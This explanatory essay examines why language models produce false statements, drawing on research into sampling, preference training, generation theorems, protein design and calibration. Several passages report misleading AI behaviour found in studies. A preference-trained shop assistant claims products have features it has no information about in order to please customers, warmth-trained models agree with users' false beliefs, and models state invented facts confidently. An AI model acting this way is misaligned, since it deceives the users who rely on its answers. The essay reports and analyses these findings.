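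Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 reduced repetition to 0.36%. Its text had a perplexity of 13.13, as measured by GPT-2 itself, close to the 12.38 of human writing. Unrestricted sampling gave 22.73, and always choosing the most likely token gave 1.50.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a mathematical reason why this works in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a "nonzero true probability". "True" here refers to the real distribution of human language, so the guarantee is that each token is a sensible one that a person might have written next, though the resulting statement may still be false.

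These controls remove some falsehoods. In the earlier example, where 98% of the training text's answers gave the population of Mars as zero, a threshold of 0.95 would leave only "zero", so the model would never answer "2.5 billion". But for Holdner's birthday, nucleus sampling would keep June 3 along with hundreds of other dates. A temperature near zero would make the model answer April 1 every time, but only because April 1 had a probability of 0.05 and the next most likely dates had 0.04. If a few misprints had put June 3 ahead, the model would give the wrong date every time.

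### Scoring sense and support separately

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google models for conversation, the largest with 137 billion weights. The team measured "sensibleness" and "groundedness" separately. Sensibleness is how often crowdworkers judged that a reply made sense in context and didn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. Groundedness is how often they found that a known source supported a reply's claims, counting only replies that made claims about the outside world.

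Sensibleness is a low bar. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70%. A reply can also be sensible but false. In one conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The claim fits the conversation, but Gascoigne did not hold a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, when Miró had already been working for more than half a century.

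The team tested the largest model after pre-training and after each of two rounds of final training. In the first round, they trained it on people's ratings of how sensible, specific, interesting and safe its replies were. The software then used the model's own predictions of those ratings to choose among several candidate replies. In the second round, the team trained the model to look up its claims with a search tool and rewrite its reply to match the results.

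| Model | Sensibleness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, pre-training only | 76.6% | 45.0% |
| 137 billion weights, pre-training only | 80.2% | 57.9% |
| 137 billion, after training on ratings | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, after training to search as well | 92.3% | 73.2% |

Search training raised groundedness by about five points while sensibleness fell by half a point, so improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. But groundedness also depends on pre-training. Making the pre-trained model larger improved groundedness more than sensibleness, perhaps because larger models can memorise more uncommon facts, as Thoppilan and colleagues suggest. Training on ratings raised groundedness by ten points, although the raters weren't checking replies against sources.

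The groundedness score also makes the gain from search look larger than it was for someone reading the replies, because it is a percentage of only the replies that make claims. Thoppilan and colleagues also report the share of all replies that make a supported claim, which rose from 50.5% to 62.3% in the search round. Together these figures imply that the share of replies making any claim rose from about 74% to 85%. The model's claims became more reliable, but it made more of them, so replies with unsupported claims fell only from about 24% of all replies before search training to 23% after it.

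Chat systems soon became hard to distinguish by how sensible their replies were. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), human judges rated whether they could understand the replies of several systems, and three quite different systems scored between 0.84 and 0.86. The study treated high scores as expected for the language models then in common use.

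### How final training works, step by step

A base model may follow a request with another request, just as it may follow one quiz question with the next. *Post-training* (2025), a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for turning such a model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

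The contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind. This step uses the same sort of penalty as pre-training, −log p, so the design standard is still how well the model fits text, but the text is now a small collection of answers that someone chose. If an example answer admits that the writer doesn't know a date, the model learns that such an admission is a fitting continuation.

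**A reward model.** Examples show a model what to write but not which of its own answers are bad. The contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. For each pair of answers, its loss is

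loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other answer 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31. Whether an answer is true affects the loss only if it affected which answer the contractors preferred, and two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

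**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step, the model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out some details, it maximises

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π is the probability the model now assigns to y given x, π₀ is the probability it assigned after training on the examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so that it doesn't drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The team also mixed in some ordinary next-token training, because without it the model got worse at several standard tests.

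People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also counted invented content in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied. Invented content appeared in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, an article about the same work, gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT and adds results for a model trained only on the example answers. It also includes scores on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions.

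| Model | Invented content, tasks with supplied text | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Example answers only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

On tasks with supplied text, the example answers produced most of the improvement, and the full procedure reversed part of it. On TruthfulQA, the examples had no effect, while the full procedure nearly doubled the score. The contractors' instructions may explain why the full procedure lost ground on tasks with supplied text. When the user's interests conflicted with other aims, the team put helpfulness first in training, but told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A longer answer can seem more helpful even if some of its details aren't in the source.

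### One base model, three products

Suppose three companies buy the same base model. One makes a tool for writing fiction, another for legal research and the third for coding. A user of the fiction tool and a user of the legal tool each ask for a case in which a court held a hotel liable for a guest's stolen luggage. Both tools produce *Harlow v. Grand Palace Hotel*, which doesn't exist.

The fiction company might train its model on the preferences of readers, who would probably like *Harlow* if it suited the story. They would rate the output lower if Harlow became Harper two pages later, so it would still have to be sensible. Google's team made a similar allowance for LaMDA. When the model was playing an invented person, it could claim "I baked three cakes last week" without a source, but a claim about Julius Caesar needed one.

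The legal company could look up every case its model cites and give a reward only if the case exists and the answer describes the ruling correctly. Citing *Harlow* would get no reward, however convincing the name. If the company instead asked busy lawyers to choose the better of two answers at a glance, a confident answer with a made-up citation might well beat an honest answer with no citation.

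The coding company has the easiest job, because it can run the code. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a request for a function that uses "FastJSON", which the user called a hypothetical Python library. The model wrote code that imported the library and added that it was much faster than the standard one. With no such library installed, the code would fail a test and earn no reward. The test would not catch the claim about speed, because it checks only what the program does.

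An invented case therefore meets one product's design standard and fails another's, even though both products had the same pre-training. A general assistant serves novelists, lawyers and programmers with one set of weights, so it must infer from each request what kind of answer is needed. *HARPO* (2026) addresses this problem with a form of reinforcement learning that aims for both faithful and creative text.

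### When final training makes things worse

Even correct example answers can make a model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on question-and-answer pairs after sorting them by whether the model could already answer the question. The model learned the new answers slowly, and as it did, it began to give more wrong answers to questions about facts it had already absorbed in pre-training. A plausible explanation is that these examples also teach the model to answer when it has no relevant information. If the weights hold nothing about Holdner, training the model to answer "April 1" rewards it for making up a date. Gekhman and colleagues also found that stopping the training early reduced the loss of accuracy, because the model had learned few of the new answers by then.

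Preference training has a different weakness. Like Ackermann and Emanuilov, DeVilling argues that it rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model says the time in Tokyo is 3:47 PM and admits that it has no access to a clock only when the user objects. "The system is working as trained", DeVilling writes of a similar case. The argument is philosophical, with no experiment behind it, and it goes too far in treating the problem as built into preference training. When Ouyang and colleagues told the preference-trained InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it wasn't certain, it tended to give true but uninformative answers, more so than GPT-3.

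Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested the idea directly. Taking up Frankfurt's notion of indifference to truth, they defined a "Bullshit Index" that compares what a model claims with the probability it gives to the claim being true. To get that probability, p, they put the claim to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. They recorded the claim itself, y, as 1 if the model asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. The index is

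BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, the correlation is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A consistent liar would deny the likely statements and assert the unlikely ones, and would also have an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on the probabilities.

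Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. The customer sees only the prices, but the assistant also has a table of features. The researchers varied what the table showed about the cheapest product. They compared Llama-3-8b, a fairly small model from Meta, before and after preference training that rewarded it for satisfying customers straight away.

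| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 on a 0-to-1 scale. Liang and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the model's claims no longer followed its probabilities closely, though the probabilities had not become much less accurate. (In GPT-4, by contrast, final training did make the probabilities less reliable.) Meanwhile, more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies received the top rating for satisfaction.

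This is strong evidence about one way of rewarding a model. The effect was much smaller in a broader test of 2,400 scenarios, where four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, each became about 8% to 10% more frequent. People disagreed a lot about what counted as each kind, though their judgments matched the scoring language model's more closely when most of them agreed.

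Preference training cut invented content roughly in half for InstructGPT, but in the shop it quadrupled false or unfounded claims about products with no information. The results probably differed because of what the raters could check. A contractor rating a summary had the source text and could see that a detail wasn't in it. A customer who could see only the price couldn't tell whether a phone had the promised feature, so a false "yes" got the same reward as a true one and was not an error by the standard that final training had set.

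Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, gave five models further training to make their replies warmer. Although none of this training was about facts, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user had expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

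### Rewards for facts

By 2026, much of the research on training for factuality had moved away from asking people which answer they prefer. The reward used in training now often comes from software that compares an answer with documents. The basic method is still the one that Ouyang and colleagues used, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out the same trade-off between a reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

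*Only Say What You Know* tests its own method against two rewards of this type. One, based on a tool called VeriScore, gives partial credit according to how well evidence supports the answer's claims. The other retrieves documents and gives the answer an all-or-nothing score. If a short biography of Mia Holdner made ten claims and eight were supported, a reward equal to the supported share would be 0.8, while an all-or-nothing reward would be 0. The model could score 1 either way by writing a single safe sentence, so the VeriScore reward includes extra credit for detail and relevance to stop the model from shortening its answers.

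Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, also point out that rewarding correct answers doesn't teach a model how confident to be, so its remaining false claims can sound as certain as its true ones. Earlier methods that trained confidence gave a whole response a single confidence score, which is little use for a biography in which the profession is well documented but the birthday is a guess. Liu and Wang first train the model to estimate its confidence in each claim separately and to match those estimates to how often the claims are correct. They then train it for factual accuracy. On four tests of long answers, their method was more accurate than the alternatives they tried. It also included as many of the relevant facts, which matters because a model can raise its accuracy by leaving things out.

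Other researchers are changing what earns the reward or when training applies it. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses rubrics to reward long answers, and *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rewards the steps towards a factual answer by checking them against a collection of texts. Mathematics and code were natural first uses of automatic rewards because a program can check a sum or run a test, whereas checking facts about the world requires documents. *PretrainRL* (2026) tackles factual hallucination during pre-training.

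A reward of this kind can only be as good as the documents it relies on. If they don't mention Holdner's birthday, the software will count even the correct date as unsupported, and the model will get the most reward by leaving the date out.

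## Novelty: why producing new text brings a risk of producing false text

A language model could avoid inventing facts, such as a person's birthday, by writing only sentences that appear in its training text. It would still repeat that text's mistakes, and some sentences that were true when written would be out of date, such as one from 2012 naming the current American president.

A model that allows only the continuations it has seen would be very bad at modelling language. Developers judge a model by its average loss on text it hasn't trained on, and almost any such text contains sentences nobody has written before. Somewhere in a new sentence, this model would give the next token a probability of 0. The loss on that token is −log 0, which is infinite, so the average is infinite too. The model would also be little use for summarising an email that arrived this morning. To do well on new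 text, a model has to generalise, which means learning patterns that let it spread probability over sentences it has never seen.

Imagine a small training text which says that the capitals of Mexico, Guatemala and Panama are Mexico City, Guatemala City and Panama City. It never mentions the capitals of Kuwait or Belize, and one page wrongly gives Australia's capital as Sydney. A model can lower its loss by learning that a capital is often the country's name followed by "City". It might then produce any of these sentences:

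| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The capital of Panama is Panama City. | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| New | The capital of Kuwait is Kuwait City. | The capital of Belize is Belize City. |

Suppose a model has learned the pattern "The capital of X is X City" and uses it to write two new sentences. "The capital of Kuwait is Kuwait City" is true, but "The capital of Belize is Belize City" is false, because the capital is Belmopan. Nothing in the model's training text separates the two countries. If training suppressed the pattern, the model would lose the true sentence along with the false one. Adding a page about Belmopan to the training text would correct the answer for Belize without changing the one for Kuwait. Generating new true sentences therefore risks generating false ones only where the training text lacks the evidence to tell them apart.

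### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied this problem as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a "language" as an infinite set of strings, where a string is any finite sequence of symbols. The set could be all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements on some subject. Only strings in the set are valid.

The game starts with a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its outputs belong to the target language. It succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output does.

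Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because identifying the target is much harder. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the target, even for simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives a toy example whose strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains every whole number, including the negative ones. Each of the others contains all the whole numbers from some starting point upwards, such as 3, 4, 5 and so on. Suppose the opponent reveals 7, 12 and 9. If the language has a starting point, it can't be above 7, so 13 is valid whichever language is the target. A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen will never make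 a mistake. But it will never output 6, which is valid if the language starts at 3 and invalid if it starts at 7.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), the same three researchers asked whether a generator can avoid errors without missing so much. They call a generator consistent if it eventually produces only valid new strings as it sees more examples. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and otherwise it suffers from mode collapse. A model that can only write "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has almost no breadth.

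No generator can have both consistency and breadth in the toy example. Suppose the opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The target may start at 0, so a consistent generator must at some point rule out every number below 0. Once it has, the opponent reveals −1 and carries on upwards. Now the target may start at −1, so the generator must eventually rule out every number below −1. The opponent then reveals −2. By repeating this forever, the opponent reveals every integer, so the target was the language with no starting point. But the generator kept ruling out infinitely many valid numbers, so it never achieved breadth.

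The same conflict arises for every list on which no algorithm can reliably name the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves this for a large class of generators, including any that write one token at a time, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* extends the result to all generators. Even if a generator is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, the task is impossible for the regular languages, a family far simpler than any human language.

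These theorems rest on strong assumptions. Each string is definitely valid or definitely invalid, and the generator sees only valid ones. Real training text contains falsehoods, and it also contains sentences that identify falsehoods, such as "it is a myth that humans use only 10% of their brains". The theorems also ignore how often errors happen. A model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an invalid string counts as inconsistent, just like one that is wrong half the time. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model without nucleus sampling or a similar cut-off can produce any string at all. It has complete breadth and no consistency, however rarely it errs. (A lower bound on the rate of false statements requires a different argument, about calibration.)

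The conflict disappears if the generator also sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the toy example, it could assume that every number is valid until it learned of one that wasn't. If it then learned that 2 is invalid and 3 is valid, it would know the language exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for final training with human feedback, which can identify wrong outputs as well as right ones. But limited feedback may not be enough. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which tabulates results in this field, lists one in which only infinite feedback helps. In the toy example, a generator that learns −1,000 is valid still can't rule out that the language starts there.

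### How much an error-free generator can cover

Kalavasis and colleagues define breadth by what a generator could produce at a given moment. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) instead counted everything a generator outputs over the endless game. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and looked at the share of the first n strings that the generator ever outputs. The lower density is roughly the level this share stays above as n grows. They proved that a generator can always reach a lower density of 1/2 and still eventually stop making errors.

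A guarantee of more than 1/2 is impossible because the opponent and the generator take turns, so the opponent can reveal about half of the strings first. This limit would hold even if the generator knew the target from the start, so it doesn't come from the need to avoid errors. If the generator output nine strings per turn, the limit would be 9/10. The 1/2 guarantee makes the trade-off considerably less severe, since a generator can stop making errors without restricting itself to a tiny part of the language.

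A model might cover half of a language overall and still produce almost nothing on one subject. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore measures coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. For some lists, an error-free generator cannot guarantee any coverage above zero by this measure.

In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) ranked strings by plausibility and gave the generator credit for a string only if it appeared before a deadline. On some lists of candidate languages, any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up with zero coverage, however generous the deadlines, because it stays too long with a small language that fits the examples so far. If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can reach coverage of 1/2 again,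 provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank.

Allowing a few errors greatly increases breadth in that setting, but not in every setting. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed a collection of too many languages to number as a list. For this collection, a generator can produce valid strings but can cover only a vanishing share of the target language. Allowing it to make errors doesn't raise that share, whatever the error rate.

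### Proteins that a network "hallucinated"

In protein design, novelty was the aim. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into depends on their sequence. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues used trRosetta, a neural network that predicts the distances between parts of the folded chain from its sequence. They started from random sequences, for which the network predicted no clear shape. Their software then made random changes one at a time, favouring those that made the prediction more distinct, until the network predicted a stable fold. In the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), Anishchenko describes the results as "just what a computer dreams up". The researchers chose the word "hallucination" themselves and, as GeekWire reported, compared their method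 to DeepDream, Google's program for generating dreamlike images from photographs.

Anishchenko's team obtained genes for 129 of the sequences and used bacteria to make the proteins. Of these sequences, 27, or about one in five, yielded a protein of uniform size that absorbed polarised light in a way consistent with the predicted shape. This test is fairly coarse, so the team also determined the detailed structures of three of the proteins, and all three closely matched the predictions.

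The method has since improved a good deal. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022), Wicky, Milles and colleagues designed proteins that join together in symmetrical groups. The crystal structures of seven differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. BindCraft, a more recent tool, uses the structure predictor AlphaFold2 to hallucinate binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. BindCraft's developers report success rates of 10% to 100% in laboratory tests, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* notes that older methods based on physics generally had success rates below 1%. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents a competing method, reports that hallucination has so far outperformed generative models at designing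 binders, though hallucination needs more computing power.

A hallucinated sequence is neither true nor false, but the prediction that it will fold into a certain shape can be false. Laboratory tests did not confirm that prediction for 102 of the 129 designs. This did little harm, because the researchers treated each design as a candidate for testing. BindCraft adds a check before the laboratory stage. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that a version of AlphaFold2 that has never trained on groups of proteins makes its own prediction, and the software discards designs that fail. An assistant that answers "June 3" has usually not tested its answer in any such way, but the reader takes it as a finding.

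The protein method also differs from a chatbot in that it searches for a sequence that a predictor scores highly, whereas a language model draws one continuation from many. The success of protein hallucination shows that invention is valuable when somebody checks the results, but given this difference, it is not evidence that a language model must produce false biographies in order to write usefully.

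### Inventing without asserting

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem suggests that a useful model can produce new text without having to produce false text. Their generator outputs new strings forever and, after some point, every one of them is valid, although it can never determine when it has reached that point. In the formal work, validity conflicts with breadth but not with novelty alone. A pocket calculator can show that 48,271 + 6,905 = 55,176, which may never have appeared in print, and a computer-checked proof can be both new and correct.

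The game also leaves out qualified statements, which ordinary language allows. A generator in the game can output 6 or not, but it can't output "perhaps 6". After seeing 7, 12 and 9, a person could say, "6 is valid unless the language starts at 7." That sentence is new and informative, and it is true whichever language the opponent chose. An assistant could likewise write that it doesn't know Mia Holdner's birthday and that June 3 would be a guess. That answer would not be a hallucination, because it would present nothing false as fact. A model can also offer an invention as part of a story, or as a hypothesis for someone to test.

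When a model marks its answer as a guess, a reader who needs the date still doesn't have it. The marking can also be wrong. "Probably June 3" would be misleading from a model that gave the date a probability of 0.04. But neither problem makes false statements unavoidable. A model has to risk them only if it must give unqualified answers to questions that its evidence doesn't settle.

### Whether reducing hallucination costs creativity

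Even if invention doesn't require falsehood in principle, the two might be hard to separate in existing models. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected methods that reduce hallucination to also reduce creativity. They tested three such methods on open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, using programming problems and story-writing tasks. One method, DoLa, relies on the fact that a model processes text in a series of stages called layers.

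| Method | How it works | Change in divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft | Mostly up, by about 2% to 8% and at most 12.5% |
| DoLa | The software subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from a later layer's | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% on code and 8% on stories |
| Retrieval | The software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction (code only) |

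Divergent creativity means producing varied and unusual ideas. For code, Banerjee and colleagues measured it as the share of programming techniques in an answer that didn't appear in a set of human solutions. For stories, they measured the variety of word sequences, which is crude because a badly written story could score well. The methods had little effect on whether the answers were correct and met the task's constraints. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions lead a model to consider more possibilities, and that DoLa subtracts layers that contribute to creative answers. They also note that the retrieved documents, mostly technical tutorials, suited the programming problems poorly, so the retrieval result is weak.

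An earlier experiment, *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), did find a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. It compared the accuracy and variety of answers taken from different layers of a model. Creativity and hallucination rose together fairly consistently across layers and model sizes, and the final layer did not always give the best balance.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each answer for both imagination and hallucination. For example, they counted an improvised repair using only the tools listed in the prompt as imagination, and a made-up programming function as hallucination. Of 189 correlations between types of imagination and types of hallucination, 23 passed their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. One was that models better at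 drawing analogies were less likely to carry over facts that didn't apply.

Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, which is too strong a claim to base on correlations. Part of the result also comes from the scoring, because two of their three versions of the imagination score gave lower scores to answers that lacked support or contained hallucinations. Those two versions produced 16 of the 22 negative correlations. The overall correlation was −0.41 by their automatic scores but only −0.14 when people rated the same answers. The weaker correlation still shows no sign of a trade-off, but it is weak evidence that imagination prevents hallucination.

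Other tests show a trade-off between variety and accuracy when they reward the two separately. *CREATE* (2026) asks models for creative chains of linked facts. GPT-5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for creative usefulness but higher for accuracy. Scores also fell as the researchers required a larger share of the facts in each chain to be correct, but this was inevitable because a stricter cut-off can only remove answers. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained models to make more varied associations and found that variety can reduce precision. The paper advises against using the models for medical or legal questions.

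Much of the disagreement is about what counts as creative. If any unusual answer earns credit, a made-up fact can raise the score, and accuracy will seem to reduce creativity. The same made-up fact lowers the score if an answer must also fit the facts and limits in the prompt.

Assistants can also lose variety for reasons unrelated to facts. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that final training generally makes models less diverse and creative, and that making them larger doesn't solve the problem. It proposes training the assistant to insert special tokens where it should write more like a base model. An assistant that writes duller stories than its base model may therefore have lost variety while learning to follow instructions, whether or not it also learned to make fewer false statements.

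## Calibration: why a well-fitted model makes some false statements

The theorems about generating from an unknown language count a model as inconsistent whether it errs half the time or once in a trillion strings. Another line of work gives a minimum error rate and provides the strongest technical form of the argument that hallucinations are not errors by a model's design standard. So far, that argument has relied only on the claim that a false birthday can fit the training text as well as the true one. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a base model that fits its training text well must produce some falsehoods of this kind.

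A well-fitted model, in this sense, is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning also meets it. For a language model, the probabilities are compared with how often people write the statements. If a calibrated model gives each statement in some group a probability of one in a million, those statements each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements people write.

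Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests words should assign some probability to sentences like this, since people write them all the time. But a model that makes one up by drawing a name, a dish, a restaurant and a day will almost always produce a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala call facts like what someone ate last Tuesday arbitrary because no rule determines them. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

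### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues published the final form of the result in *Nature* in 2026. It extends the 2024 version to cover both prompts and "I don't know" responses. The proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a text is valid.

The proof divides all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, into valid texts (V) and errors (E). For the question of Mia Holdner's birthday, E contains 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, and V contains the right date and "I don't know". The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model.

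Now imagine a test called "Is it valid?" Half of its items are valid texts, which appear in the same proportions as in real text. The other half are errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. Theorem 1 connects it to err, the probability that the model produces an error when it writes:

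err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, here 2/364 or about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the rule accepts and those texts' share of real text.

The rule can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the rule rejects a valid text, the model has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts, as a group, the right total probability. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the total must fall on errors.

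Three simple models show how the theorem works. Suppose that real text always gives Holdner's birthday as April 1.

| How the model answers | Share of answers that are false | δ | Minimum that the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date is equally likely | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always "June 3" | 100% | 1 | None |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | None |

The first model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, including April 1, and gets the valid half of the test wrong. That makes err_iiv 0.5, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.995. The other two models are badly miscalibrated, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either. A model has to give up calibration to avoid these errors, but doing so doesn't necessarily help, since one of these two models is never wrong and the other always is.

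This proof does not depend on a model writing one token at a time, so Kalai and colleagues warned in the 2025 preprint against the popular claim that models hallucinate because they only predict the next word. The *Nature* paper traces hallucination to "next-word pretraining", but the cause it identifies is fitting the distribution of text from a limited sample. A model that learned to produce whole documents at once would face the same bound if it were equally well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala allow that the order of writing might still matter, because a model with limited computing power can begin a sentence that has no true ending.

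### Why pre-training keeps δ small

The theorem guarantees errors only when a model is close to calibrated, and pre-training pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to the texts above the cut-off, but those texts make up only 60% of real text, so δ is 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by 0.375 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 would bring the 80% down to 60% and lower the average loss by about 0.10.

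Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss at the start of such an adjustment. If δ isn't zero, some such adjustment lowers the loss, so training has stopped before reaching a minimum. This reasoning holds if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is plausible for a large network.

Pre-training also discourages the model from abstaining unprompted. Suppose a base model has never seen Mia Holdner's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Its loss on a new page that states the date is −log(1/365), or about 5.9. If it instead gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the dates, its loss would be about 10.5. Guessing gives the lower loss because a biography that begins "Mia Holdner was born on" rarely continues with "I don't know."

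The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They compare the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The probabilities closely matched the frequencies before reinforcement learning but not after. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the charts but warned that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

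Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues came closer to testing the meaning of written answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled many answers to each question from each model and used another language model to group the ones that meant the same thing. If 70% of the answers to a question meant "Paris", they counted the model as 70% confident in Paris. They then checked whether the most common answer was right on about 70% of the questions with that level of confidence. They tested models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights on questions from four datasets.

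Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence. Models that had been through final training were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pre-training can correct overconfidence, in the way described above, if the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. A chain of reasoning makes the final answer hard to predict at the start. The researchers proved part of this, but the rest depends on weaker results and the experiments.

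*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same decline after final training, even when accuracy improves. It attributes part of the decline to the conversational format and cites a finding that assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

### Facts that appear once

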